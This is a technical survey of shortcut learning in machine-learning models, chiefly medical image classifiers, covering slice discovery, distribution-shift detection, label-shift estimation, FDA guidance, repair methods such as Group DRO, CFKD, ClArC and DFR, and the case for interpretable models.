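A slice is a group of cases that share some attribute, and slice discovery is the automatic search for slices where a model does badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version. They clustered the test images by the network's internal description of each one, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, a difference that someone looking at the two clusters might well have spotted. On the limb X-rays, the clusters hardly separated the groups that mattered.

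*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a later method, uses a separate network instead of the model's internal description. This network turns both images and text into lists of numbers, placing an image close to text that describes it. Domino then looks for clusters of cases with similar images, similar correct labels and similar predictions, so a cluster can consist mainly of one kind of mistake. Finally, it searches for a phrase close to each cluster, such as a description of what the images show.

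To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a model with a known weak slice. In some settings the slice was rare in the training data, in others its labels were unreliable, and in others the model could rely on a correlated feature. Domino found the known slice in only 36% of the settings, but earlier methods found it in at most 23%.

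Slice discovery groups a model's mistakes, so it can't reveal a shortcut that hasn't caused any in the test data. If every ill patient's scan had the marker and no healthy patient's scan did, a model that relied on the marker would make no mistakes. In Domino's correlation settings, the correlation strength was between 0.2 and 0.8, so there were always exceptions. The early COVID-19 datasets, in which all the positive scans came from one collection, would have been a much harder test.

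Even when an algorithm finds a slice, people have to interpret it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object. The students wrote down what they thought the photographs in each group had in common, for example "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual.

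| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| Slices from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Slices from Domino | 73% |

Only Domino did significantly better than randomly chosen mistakes. Slices that looked convincing were no more reliable than the others: descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all slices from the two algorithms. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

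Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms pick out the errors within a group and leave out the successes. Suppose a model detects 90 of 100 giraffes photographed at dusk. An algorithm could return only the ten it missed, and a person would reasonably conclude that the model fails at dusk. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats discovered slices as hypotheses. To help developers test them, it offers a tool that tries to find every example in a group.

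Chance produces false leads too. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and someone checks 1,000 random groups of 20 cases, about 11 groups will have an error rate of 30% or more. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which audits language models, therefore presents the results of one such search as candidates, not confirmed findings. Testing the candidates on new data would remove most of the false leads.

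Newer methods address some of these weaknesses. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes slices in terms of concepts the model itself uses, but it needs a complete and reliable set of concept labels. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) sorts X-rays by their mix of coarse and fine detail, which varies with sharpness and noise, rather than clustering the network's internal representations. Training encourages a network to ignore differences in how an image was taken, so clustering those representations can hide the faults that cause errors.

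The AUC of Halimi and colleagues' networks varied more across these groups than across random groups of the same size and class balance, sometimes nearly twice as much. That comparison pooled scans from four collections, so some of the groups may just reflect which collection the scans came from. When they analysed the collections separately, the AUC still varied between groups. The AUC was often lower on the most unusual images than on the rest, but sometimes higher, so an unusual image is a reason to check the model, not evidence that it has failed.

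### Detecting changed inputs

Once a model is in use, new cases arrive before anyone knows the correct answers. A two-sample test can still compare the new inputs with the old ones and estimate how likely a difference at least that large would be if nothing had changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one number at a time. If $F_p(z)$ is the share of old cases with a value of at most $z$, and $F_q(z)$ is the same share for new cases, the test uses the largest gap between them:

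$$Z=\sup_z|F_p(z)-F_q(z)|$$

An image has thousands of pixels, so testing each one would give many false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With ten tests and an overall rate of 5%, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.5%.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an early comparison of methods for detecting distribution shift, simulated shifts in two collections of small images. The changes included adding noise, rotating the images and removing some or all of the examples of one class. The best method overall compared the class probabilities that a trained classifier gave to the old and new images, rather than the pixels. Averaged over the simulated shifts, it detected the change 47% of the time with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. Testing one number at a time worked about as well as testing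 all of them together.

That last result may not hold for a broken shortcut, because none of the simulated shifts changed only the relationship between features. In the earlier clinic example, half the patients are ill and the marker changes from informative to random. Suppose the scans also show a shadow on the lung in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and that the shadow and the marker are independent among patients with the same diagnosis.

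| What the scan shows | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Marker and shadow | 37% | 25% |
| Marker only | 13% | 25% |
| Shadow only | 13% | 25% |
| Neither | 37% | 25% |

The marker appears in half of all scans both before and after the change, and so does the shadow. A test on either feature alone would therefore find no change, even with millions of scans. Comparing the model's outputs would not help either, because a model that relies on the marker flags half the patients in both periods, even though its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%.

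A test that considers both features together can detect the change. One option is a domain classifier, a second model trained to tell old cases from new ones. It could classify a case as "old" when the marker and shadow agree and "new" when they don't, and it would be right 62% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. Such changes are harder to find in real data, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs and the link could involve more than two features. If the scans showed no shadow or other sign of illness, the inputs would be identical before and after the change, and no test without labels could detect the failure.

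A test can also raise an alarm when the model is working well. Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, which did no harm. To distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, the researchers suggest labelling the new cases that a domain classifier rates most distinctive and checking the model's accuracy on those. This required labels for between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of the new cases.

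### Estimating prevalence from the model's flags

If people know what kind of shift has occurred, they can sometimes estimate its size without labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) show how to do this for label shift in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Let $y$ be the true class and $\hat y$ the predicted one, and let $p$ and $q$ be the old and new distributions. Then

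$$q(\hat y)=\sum_y p(\hat y\mid y)\,q(y)$$

The old labelled data give $p(\hat y\mid y)$, and counting the model's new predictions gives $q(\hat y)$. Only the new prevalence, $q(y)$, is unknown.

Suppose a model flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If the prevalence is $\pi$, the share of all patients it flags is

$$0.9\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)=0.1+0.8\,\pi$$

At first the model flags 26% of patients, so the estimated prevalence is (0.26 − 0.1)/0.8, or 20%. Later it flags 42%, so the estimate rises to 40%. The estimated share of flags that are correct rises from 0.18/0.26, or 69%, to 0.36/0.42, or 86%.

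With 500 new patients, random variation in the number of flags gives the estimate a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. For a poor model that flagged 60% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones, the margin would be about 22 points, because the divisor would be 0.2 instead of 0.8. If the model flagged both groups equally often, the divisor would be zero and no estimate would be possible.

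The calculation is valid only if ill patients' scans look the same as before, and healthy patients' scans do too. Under this label-shift assumption, $p(x\mid y)=q(x\mid y)$, the model still flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The assumption is plausible during a pneumonia outbreak, when more people are ill but the disease hasn't changed.

A broken shortcut violates this assumption. For example, the model might flag patients because of a marker that used to be on 90% of ill patients' scans and 10% of healthy patients' scans. The prevalence stays at 20%, but staff start putting the marker on 42% of scans regardless of illness. The model again flags 42% of patients, and the formula again gives a prevalence of 40%. But only 20% of flagged patients are ill, not 86%, and the model's accuracy has dropped from 90% to 55%.

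Doctors can't tell from the number of flags whether there is an outbreak or the shortcut has broken, but they can find out by examining a small sample of flagged patients. Among 50 such patients, they would expect to find about 43 ill in an outbreak and about 10 if the shortcut had broken. If it had broken, correcting the model for an outbreak without this check would raise the predicted risk for flagged patients, most of whom would not be ill.

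### Estimating accuracy, and warning only of harm

Estimating accuracy directly has similar problems. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence. At the clinic where half the patients are ill, a well-calibrated model that relies on the marker is 90% confident in every prediction. After the marker becomes random, the model is still 90% confident but is right only half the time. Lipton and colleagues point out that one can't estimate performance on new data without assuming something about how the data have changed.

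Other methods train a second model to do well on the old data but disagree with the original model on as many new cases as possible. If this is easy to do, the old data gave little reason to prefer one model's answers on those cases over the other's. At the clinic, a second model that used the lung shadow would disagree with the original on 26% of the old scans and 50% of the new ones. This approach could in principle detect the broken shortcut, but it would not show which model was right.

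*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) adapts the idea to prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are foundation models for tables of data. PFNs learn from millions of artificial datasets, and can then take a labelled table as input and make predictions for new rows without further training. Training a rival PFN is impractical, so the paper's method, CALD, briefly adjusts the last part of the original, training it to stay correct on a set of old labelled cases while changing its original predictions on the new ones. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these goals conflict and the loss on the old cases stays high. If the new cases are different, the network can meet both goals more easily and the loss is lower. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is lower than in 95% of trial runs on unshifted data.

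Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other detectors on 14 datasets. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven datasets had shifts that did. In Adult Income, a dataset for predicting earnings, the shift raised accuracy by 9.4 points. Twelve of the 15 other detectors still raised an alarm every time, while CALD never did.

CALD's success at detecting harmful shifts depended on the network. With the PFN TabICL, it detected the harm at least 99% of the time in six of the seven datasets, including Waterbirds, where the background is a well-known shortcut. With another PFN, TabPFN, it detected the harm in Waterbirds only 46% of the time. CALD also gave false alarms. With either network, it raised an alarm at least 92% of the time on bank marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, and on hospital readmission data, where accuracy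 rose by 2.3 points.

The researchers chose one of CALD's settings for each dataset using data they knew had shifted. A hospital would not have such data, but they report that a fixed setting gave similar results on average. They also argue that no monitor that uses only the inputs can perfectly distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Harm depends on whether more cases fall where the model makes mistakes, but such a monitor also responds to other changes. CALD does not cover pure label shift and concept shift, so it can't replace regular checks against real diagnoses.

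### What the US regulator expects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets* calls evaluation on subsets an important requirement for FDA approval. In December 2024, the agency issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers get approval for changes to a model in advance. A plan must describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

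Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 encouraged manufacturers to plan how they would monitor a model's performance in use and respond if it declined. A change control plan could cover retraining on recent scans after such a decline. But if those scans contain the same misleading marker, the model may learn the shortcut again.

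## Repairing an opaque model

Retraining on more scans of the same kind won't remove a shortcut, because using it still lowers the average loss. A repair has to change the data, the training objective, or how the model represents each case internally. Of the invented clinic's 1,000 patients, 450 are ill and have a marker on their scan, 50 are ill without a marker, 50 are healthy with one, and 450 are healthy without one.

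### Changing the data

The simplest repair is to balance the four groups. Developers can keep 50 scans from each and discard the other 800, or keep all 1,000 and count each scan from the two small groups nine times. Either way, the marker becomes equally common among ill and healthy patients, so it no longer helps predict illness. Discarding scans is wasteful when the link is strong. If 98% of the scans followed the pattern, each small group would have ten scans and a balanced set only 40. Counting scans repeatedly keeps all the data, but a large network can still memorise the few exceptions.

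Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds new images to the small groups instead. The method, described by Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, starts with a trained model and a generator that makes small, realistic changes to an image until the model's prediction flips. For a marked scan of an ill patient, the generator might erase the marker, switching the model's prediction to "healthy". A teacher, such as a doctor, then compares the two images. The lungs still show the disease, so the teacher rejects the new prediction, and the new image joins the training data as "ill, no marker". If the generator had cleared the lungs instead, the teacher would have accepted the prediction. Delzer and Bender discard such images because they mostly belong to groups that are already large. The developers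 then retrain the model on the enlarged dataset.

CFKD can fill a group that is empty in the training data, which the other repairs below can't do. Bender and colleagues measure its progress by the share of generated changes that the teacher accepts. Validation accuracy would be misleading because the validation images contain the same shortcut.

The method depends heavily on both the teacher and the generator. Bender and colleagues tested it on Squares, a set of artificial images in which the model should judge the brightness of a small square but can use the brightness of the background instead. A human teacher improved the model, while a teacher who accepted and rejected changes at random reduced its accuracy to chance. With a newer generator called SCE, accuracy on balanced Squares data rose from 51.1% to 94.5%. Of three older generators, one raised accuracy to 88.1% and two produced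 no gain. On tissue images, none of the older generators helped, and two made the model worse.

### Changing the objective

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) keeps the data as they are and replaces the average loss with the loss of the group where the model does worst. If group $g$ has $n_g$ training examples, training minimises

$$\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

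At the clinic, a rule based on the marker is wrong for 10% of patients overall but for everyone in the two small groups. Suppose, as before, that a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, whether or not they have a marker. A rule based on the shadow is then wrong for 20% of patients in every group. If the loss is the error rate, plain training selects the marker rule because its average error is lower (10% against 20%), while Group DRO selects the shadow rule because its worst-group error is lower (20% against 100%).

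Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that this argument fails for large networks. Such a network can fit every training example perfectly, so even its highest group loss is close to zero, and training does not penalize it for using the shortcut. The researchers therefore restricted the networks, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping training early.

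The experiments used three datasets. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto land or water. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it, and a word like "never" was a misleading sign of contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

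| Dataset | Restriction | Plain training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

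On the two image datasets, the same restrictions made plain training worse, because a network that can't fit all the training data loses accuracy on the smallest groups first. Group DRO prevents this, and its average accuracy was less than three percentage points below that of plain training under the same restriction.

Models still tend to do worse on small groups in new data than in training. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant the developers choose. With groups of 392 and 8 images, this term is seven times as large for the smaller group.

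Another way to change the objective is to penalise the model for responding to the confounder. A method called Right for the Right Reasons penalises high attribution scores in parts of the image that people have marked as irrelevant. It is better suited to confounders like a token in the corner than to a blur or colour cast, which covers the same pixels as the lungs.

Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC) avoids that problem by using a concept vector $v$, the direction in a hidden layer that corresponds to the confounder. If $h$ is the layer's activations and $g$ is the rest of the network's calculation, the loss becomes, leaving out an optional weight for each class,

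$$L=L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\big(\nabla g(h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

In the first of the two networks described earlier, the output is the first hidden unit plus twice the second, and the sensitivity to the marker is $5/\sqrt{10}$, so the penalty is $2.5\lambda$. Changing the output weights from 1 and 2 to −1 and 3 would reduce the penalty to zero, because the marker adds 3 to the first unit and 1 to the second, and these effects would then cancel. The shadow adds 1 to each unit, so it would still raise the score, but by 2 instead of 3.

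### Changing the representation

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) can produce the same new weights without a concept vector. Developers freeze every layer except the last, then refit that layer on a small set of images with groups of equal size. In this balanced set, the marker doesn't help predict illness, so giving it weight doesn't improve the refitted layer's predictions.

This works only if the network has already learned the relevant features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds. They trained a network on images in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. When the background always matched the bird in training, the figures were 38.4% and 94%.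 Even that network could recognise the birds, though it usually relied on the scenery in images that included it.

The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have given them good features for birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results in networks without pretraining. They used images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder picture. When the digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%, as Shah's work would suggest. Refitting the last layer still gave high accuracy if the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing. When the digit matched the label in at most 99% of training images, refitting also worked for pictures of cars and trucks. Shah's experiments had shown which feature the networks used for their predictions, but the networks had often learned the harder feature as well.

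Sometimes the useful information doesn't reach the last layer. If the tiny network had only its first hidden unit, which adds the shadow to three times the marker, no output weight could separate the shadow from the marker. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) address this problem in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* by refitting a classifier on features selected from all layers. They report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

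Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) edits the activations themselves. It replaces $h$ with

$$h'=(I-vv^\top)\,h+vv^\top z$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average activation of images in one class that lack the confounder. The first term removes whatever lies along the confounder's direction, and the second puts back the same amount for every image.

In the tiny network, $v=(3,1)/\sqrt{10}$. If all the unmarked scans used to compute the average show a shadow, then $z=(1,1)$. A scan with both the marker and the shadow has activations (4, 2), and the projection moves them to (1, 1), the activations of a scan with only the shadow. A scan without a shadow ends up at (1.2, 0.4), whether or not it has the marker. The marker therefore no longer affects the score, which is 3 for any scan with a shadow and 2 for any scan without one.

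The projection has also weakened the useful signal from the shadow, which now raises the score by 1 instead of 3 because its direction in the hidden layer overlaps with the marker's. P-ClArC works best when the two directions are at right angles. With the old threshold of 4, the model would no longer flag anyone, so the developers would have to fine-tune the layers that follow the projection. They would have to keep the earlier layers fixed, or the network could learn to represent the marker in a new direction.

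### What people have to supply

| Method | What it changes | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | The mix of training images | Group labels for the images to balance |
| CFKD | Adds generated images | A verdict on each generated image |
| Group DRO | The loss | Group labels for all training images |
| RR-ClArC | The loss | Confounder labels for a representative sample |
| P-ClArC | The activations in one layer | Confounder labels for a representative sample |
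| DFR | The last layer | Group labels for a small balanced set, preferably of images left out of training |

Developers usually need group labels for the validation images too, to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty. CFKD doesn't need group labels, but a human teacher may have to judge many images. Delzer and Bender generated four changed images for each original, so a teacher would have had to judge 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000.

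### How well the repairs work with little data

Earlier tests of DFR and Group DRO often had hundreds of images even in the small groups. Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study, from April 2026, used far fewer. For four of their five tasks, they built datasets of 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version of each dataset, the confounder agreed with the class in 98% of images, so each of the two small groups had eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, the confounder appeared in half of the images in one class and 2% of those in the other, so there was only one small group.

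Besides Squares, the tasks were to recognise smiling faces, where the confounder was the opacity of an added watermark; blond hair, where it was the person's sex; breast cancer in tissue images from the Camelyon17 collection, where it was the colour cast of each hospital's images; and the maturity of ovarian follicles, where it was their size. The follicle dataset has 1,507 images, and its misleading link between size and maturity occurs naturally.

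Before repair, the network for symmetric Squares had a validation accuracy of 97.5%. Its accuracy was 51.1% on a test set with groups of equal size, about what it would have scored by using only the background.

The table gives test accuracy, in percent, when the researchers supplied correct group labels. The first number in each pair is the average over the four groups, and the second is the worst-group accuracy.

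| Dataset | Unrepaired | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
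| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
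| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine rows, but the highest worst-group accuracy in only four. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it left the average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy, while DFR had the best average and Group DRO the best worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender inspected the generated tissue images and couldn't tell what had gone wrong. A hospital would need a pathologist to investigate such a failure, and might not notice it without a balanced test set.

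DFR's poor results are weak evidence of how it performs under the conditions its developers recommend. Kirichenko and colleagues advise refitting the last layer on images left out of training. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender refitted the layer on training images, only 32 of them in the constructed datasets. In most cases the network already classified all of these correctly, so the loss was almost zero and the weights hardly changed. The follicle data supplied 372 images for refitting, and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. DFR raised the average on this dataset by ten points.

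CFKD had a different kind of advantage. Its teacher was a second neural network, trained on a balanced version of the data as a stand-in for a human expert, and no other method had access to what that network had learned. Bender and colleagues consider CFKD disadvantaged because the other methods received perfect group labels. Both points are fair, but a developer who had the teacher's balanced data could have trained the original model on it. It would be more useful to know how well CFKD works with human teachers on difficult images, but Bender and colleagues tested it with a human teacher only on Squares.

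The study is also less independent than readers might expect of a reproducibility study. Bender was first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD and of the work on the SCE generator. Delzer and Bender also co-wrote the 2025 paper on CFKD. The 2025 and 2026 papers report identical scores for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC on all five datasets they share, so the 2026 scores can't count as a second confirmation. Most of the DFR scores differ by four to nine points, some higher and some lower.

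### Choosing a repaired model with two images

With two validation images in a small group, the accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If a repaired model classifies half of all images in the two small groups correctly, it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four validation images right. A developer who tried 100 such models would find about six that looked perfect.

This kind of luck visibly affected the results. On the follicle data, which had more validation images than that, the P-ClArC model with the best validation score had an average test accuracy of 76.6%. The same settings with a different kind of concept vector would have given 81.1%. RR-ClArC has more settings, and small changes to them could alter its accuracy drastically. DFR and Group DRO were less affected because they have few settings.

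Delzer and Bender also repeated the repairs with group labels from SpRAy, which sorts attribution maps into clusters. The table gives the share of images in each SpRAy group that belonged there. It omits the constructed datasets for which SpRAy produced no usable labels.

| Dataset | Class A, no confounder | Class A, confounder | Class B, no confounder | Class B, confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
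| Squares, symmetric | 100% | 100% | 81.8% | 99.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 99.1% | 20.0% | 58.3% | 99.4% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | none usable | none usable | 72.7% | 99.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 71.3% | 64.5% | 99.8% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 87.3% | 76.1% | 63.4% | 96.5% |

The 20% for smiling faces means that only six of the 30 images SpRAy put in the group belonged there, and the true group had ten. Even these labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers drew the boundaries by hand on plots of the data, already knowing which confounder they were looking for. Someone without that knowledge would probably have done worse.

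SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a feature other than the intended confounder. It separated tissue images with a black bar across them, all of which showed healthy tissue in that sample, and it grouped the portraits by background colour. These groupings did not help label the intended confounder, but they could have been useful to a developer looking for unknown shortcuts.

Most repairs became less effective with SpRAy's labels. On the follicle data, RR-ClArC's average fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the unrepaired model. But it rose from 79.6% to 86.8% on symmetric Squares, where SpRAy had mislabelled only about three of the 1,000 images. Worse labels can't explain an improvement, so a seven-point gap between two methods in the main table may also be due to chance. The 42-point gap between CFKD and DFR on symmetric Squares is much less likely to be.

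### Plain training as a competitor

Research on domain generalisation has a broader aim than removing a known shortcut. It seeks to train a model on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, so that it works at a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared algorithms for this purpose on DomainBed, a common testbed with seven datasets. When they implemented plain training carefully, it performed as well as the best methods of the time. They also argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, the same difficulty Delzer and Bender faced.

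*Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) suggests that the success of domain generalization algorithms depends mostly on how they balance training accuracy against model complexity. If so, developers can get the same benefit from plain training by limiting the model's complexity and choosing the limit by testing on one held-out data source at a time. The paper's experiments on DomainBed support this.

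Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled another benchmark, *WILDS*, from distribution shifts that occur in practice. Delzer and Bender list WILDS and DomainBed among the independent comparisons that often give mixed results, in which plain training sometimes matches or beats specialised methods.

These findings are compatible with the large gains from Group DRO on CelebA. In that case, the researchers knew the confounder, labelled it in every training image and measured accuracy in the groups where relying on it caused errors. A general-purpose algorithm usually receives only the source of each image. If the new source differs in many small ways, there may be no single shortcut to remove. The case for specialised repairs is therefore strongest when someone can identify the confounder and label it in enough data.

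Starting with a better model can also reduce how much repair is needed. Bender and colleagues repeated the symmetric Camelyon17 experiment with UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images. Before any repair, a simple classifier on top of UNI's features had an average group accuracy of 70.6%, compared with 55.3% for the small network trained from scratch. Pretraining had reduced the shortcut's effect but not removed it, since CFKD still raised the UNI classifier's accuracy to 75.2%. CFKD raised the small network's accuracy to 78.7%, so the small network ended up ahead.

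### Removing features from a language model

In a language model, the confounder may be a concept such as a person's gender, which is spread over many words. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) proposes SHIFT, a repair that works on the model's activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A person reads the texts that activate each important feature, decides which features are irrelevant to the task and switches those off.

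*Sparse Feature Circuits* tested SHIFT, a method in which a person switches off the features a classifier shouldn't use, on short biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier meant to recognise the profession relied largely on gender. With the features related to gender switched off, the retrained classifier did about as well on balanced data as one trained on balanced data from the start. SHIFT needed no group labels and no examples of female professors or male nurses. But gender is easy to recognise in a list of features, and a person has to know that it shouldn't matter.

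A later paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), compared classifiers built on these features with simpler ones built directly on a model's activations. It found no consistent advantage for the autoencoders, including in tests with few examples, wrong labels or distribution shift. This is only indirect evidence against SHIFT, because the paper tested whether the features make better classifiers, while SHIFT uses them to decide what to remove. The result does suggest that a classifier isn't more robust just because its inputs have readable names.

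### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

Most of these repairs work only on a shortcut that someone has already identified, because group labels and concept vectors both require a suspected confounder. Balancing the data for one confounder leaves any others in place. Balancing for several at once makes the groups much smaller, because one confounder with two values divides two classes into four groups, and five such confounders divide them into 64.

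The Just Train Twice method doesn't need group labels in the training data. It trains a weak first model, treats the examples that model gets wrong as likely members of the small groups, and gives them more weight when training the final model. It still uses a small validation set with group labels. Like slice discovery, it can't help if the shortcut has no exceptions in the data.

CFKD comes closest to repairing an unknown shortcut, since the teacher only has to judge whether the disease is still visible. When Bender and colleagues removed the artificial link between confounder and class, CFKD still improved the model. They infer that it had corrected other confounders they didn't know about, although the teacher may also have passed on a better understanding of the task. The generator must still find and change the cue, and the teacher must judge the result correctly.

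Srivastava and colleagues ask people what the data might be missing. Annotators see a training example with its label and write down another reason the two might go together, such as smoking for a thin patient with heart disease. The researchers then train the model to do well even if those reasons become more or less common. Accuracy improved by 5% to 10% on a digit-recognition task with hidden rotations, and by 1.5% to 5% on records of police stops in New York, where the hidden variable was location. The annotators didn't have to know which shortcut the model had learned, but training could protect the model only against changes related to the reasons they thought of.

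## Interpretable models in medicine

Most repairs to an opaque model require someone to find the shortcut first. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions it is better to start with a model people can read. Medical researchers faced this choice in the mid-1990s, when they found from a readable model that asthma appeared, in their data, to protect patients against dying from pneumonia.

### Rudin's argument

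Rudin argues that any post hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong for some inputs. If a simple model used as the explanation agrees with the opaque one 90% of the time, a doctor reading it can't tell whether the current patient is in the other 10%. The simple model may also reach the same predictions using different features. At the two invented hospitals, a rule based on patients' postcodes could closely imitate a model that uses the scanner's trace, and a developer who trusted the rule would look for the fault in the wrong place.

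But an explanation doesn't have to be complete to expose a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag using maps that left out most of what the horse classifier computed. Someone searching for errors can check an explanation by editing the input, so a misleading one only wastes time. Rudin's point is stronger for a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a single prediction and has no time to run such a check.

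Rudin also argues that explanations make troubleshooting harder. When a prediction looks wrong, the fault may be in the model or in the explanation, so developers have two models to debug instead of one. In Adebayo's experiments, for example, maps highlighted a hospital tag even for models that did not use it. But developers can avoid the second model by testing the first one directly, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays. She also writes that the word "portable" on Zech's X-rays would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", which implies that an explanation would have been enough. "Never" is probably too strong for either kind of model, since most of Adebayo's participants did not reject a faulty classifier even when shown an explanation.

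Replacing opaque models with interpretable ones makes sense only if it doesn't lose much accuracy. Rudin argues that it doesn't for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or blood pressure. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well, and one won a prize. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) go further and claim that people can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even where they now use deep neural networks.

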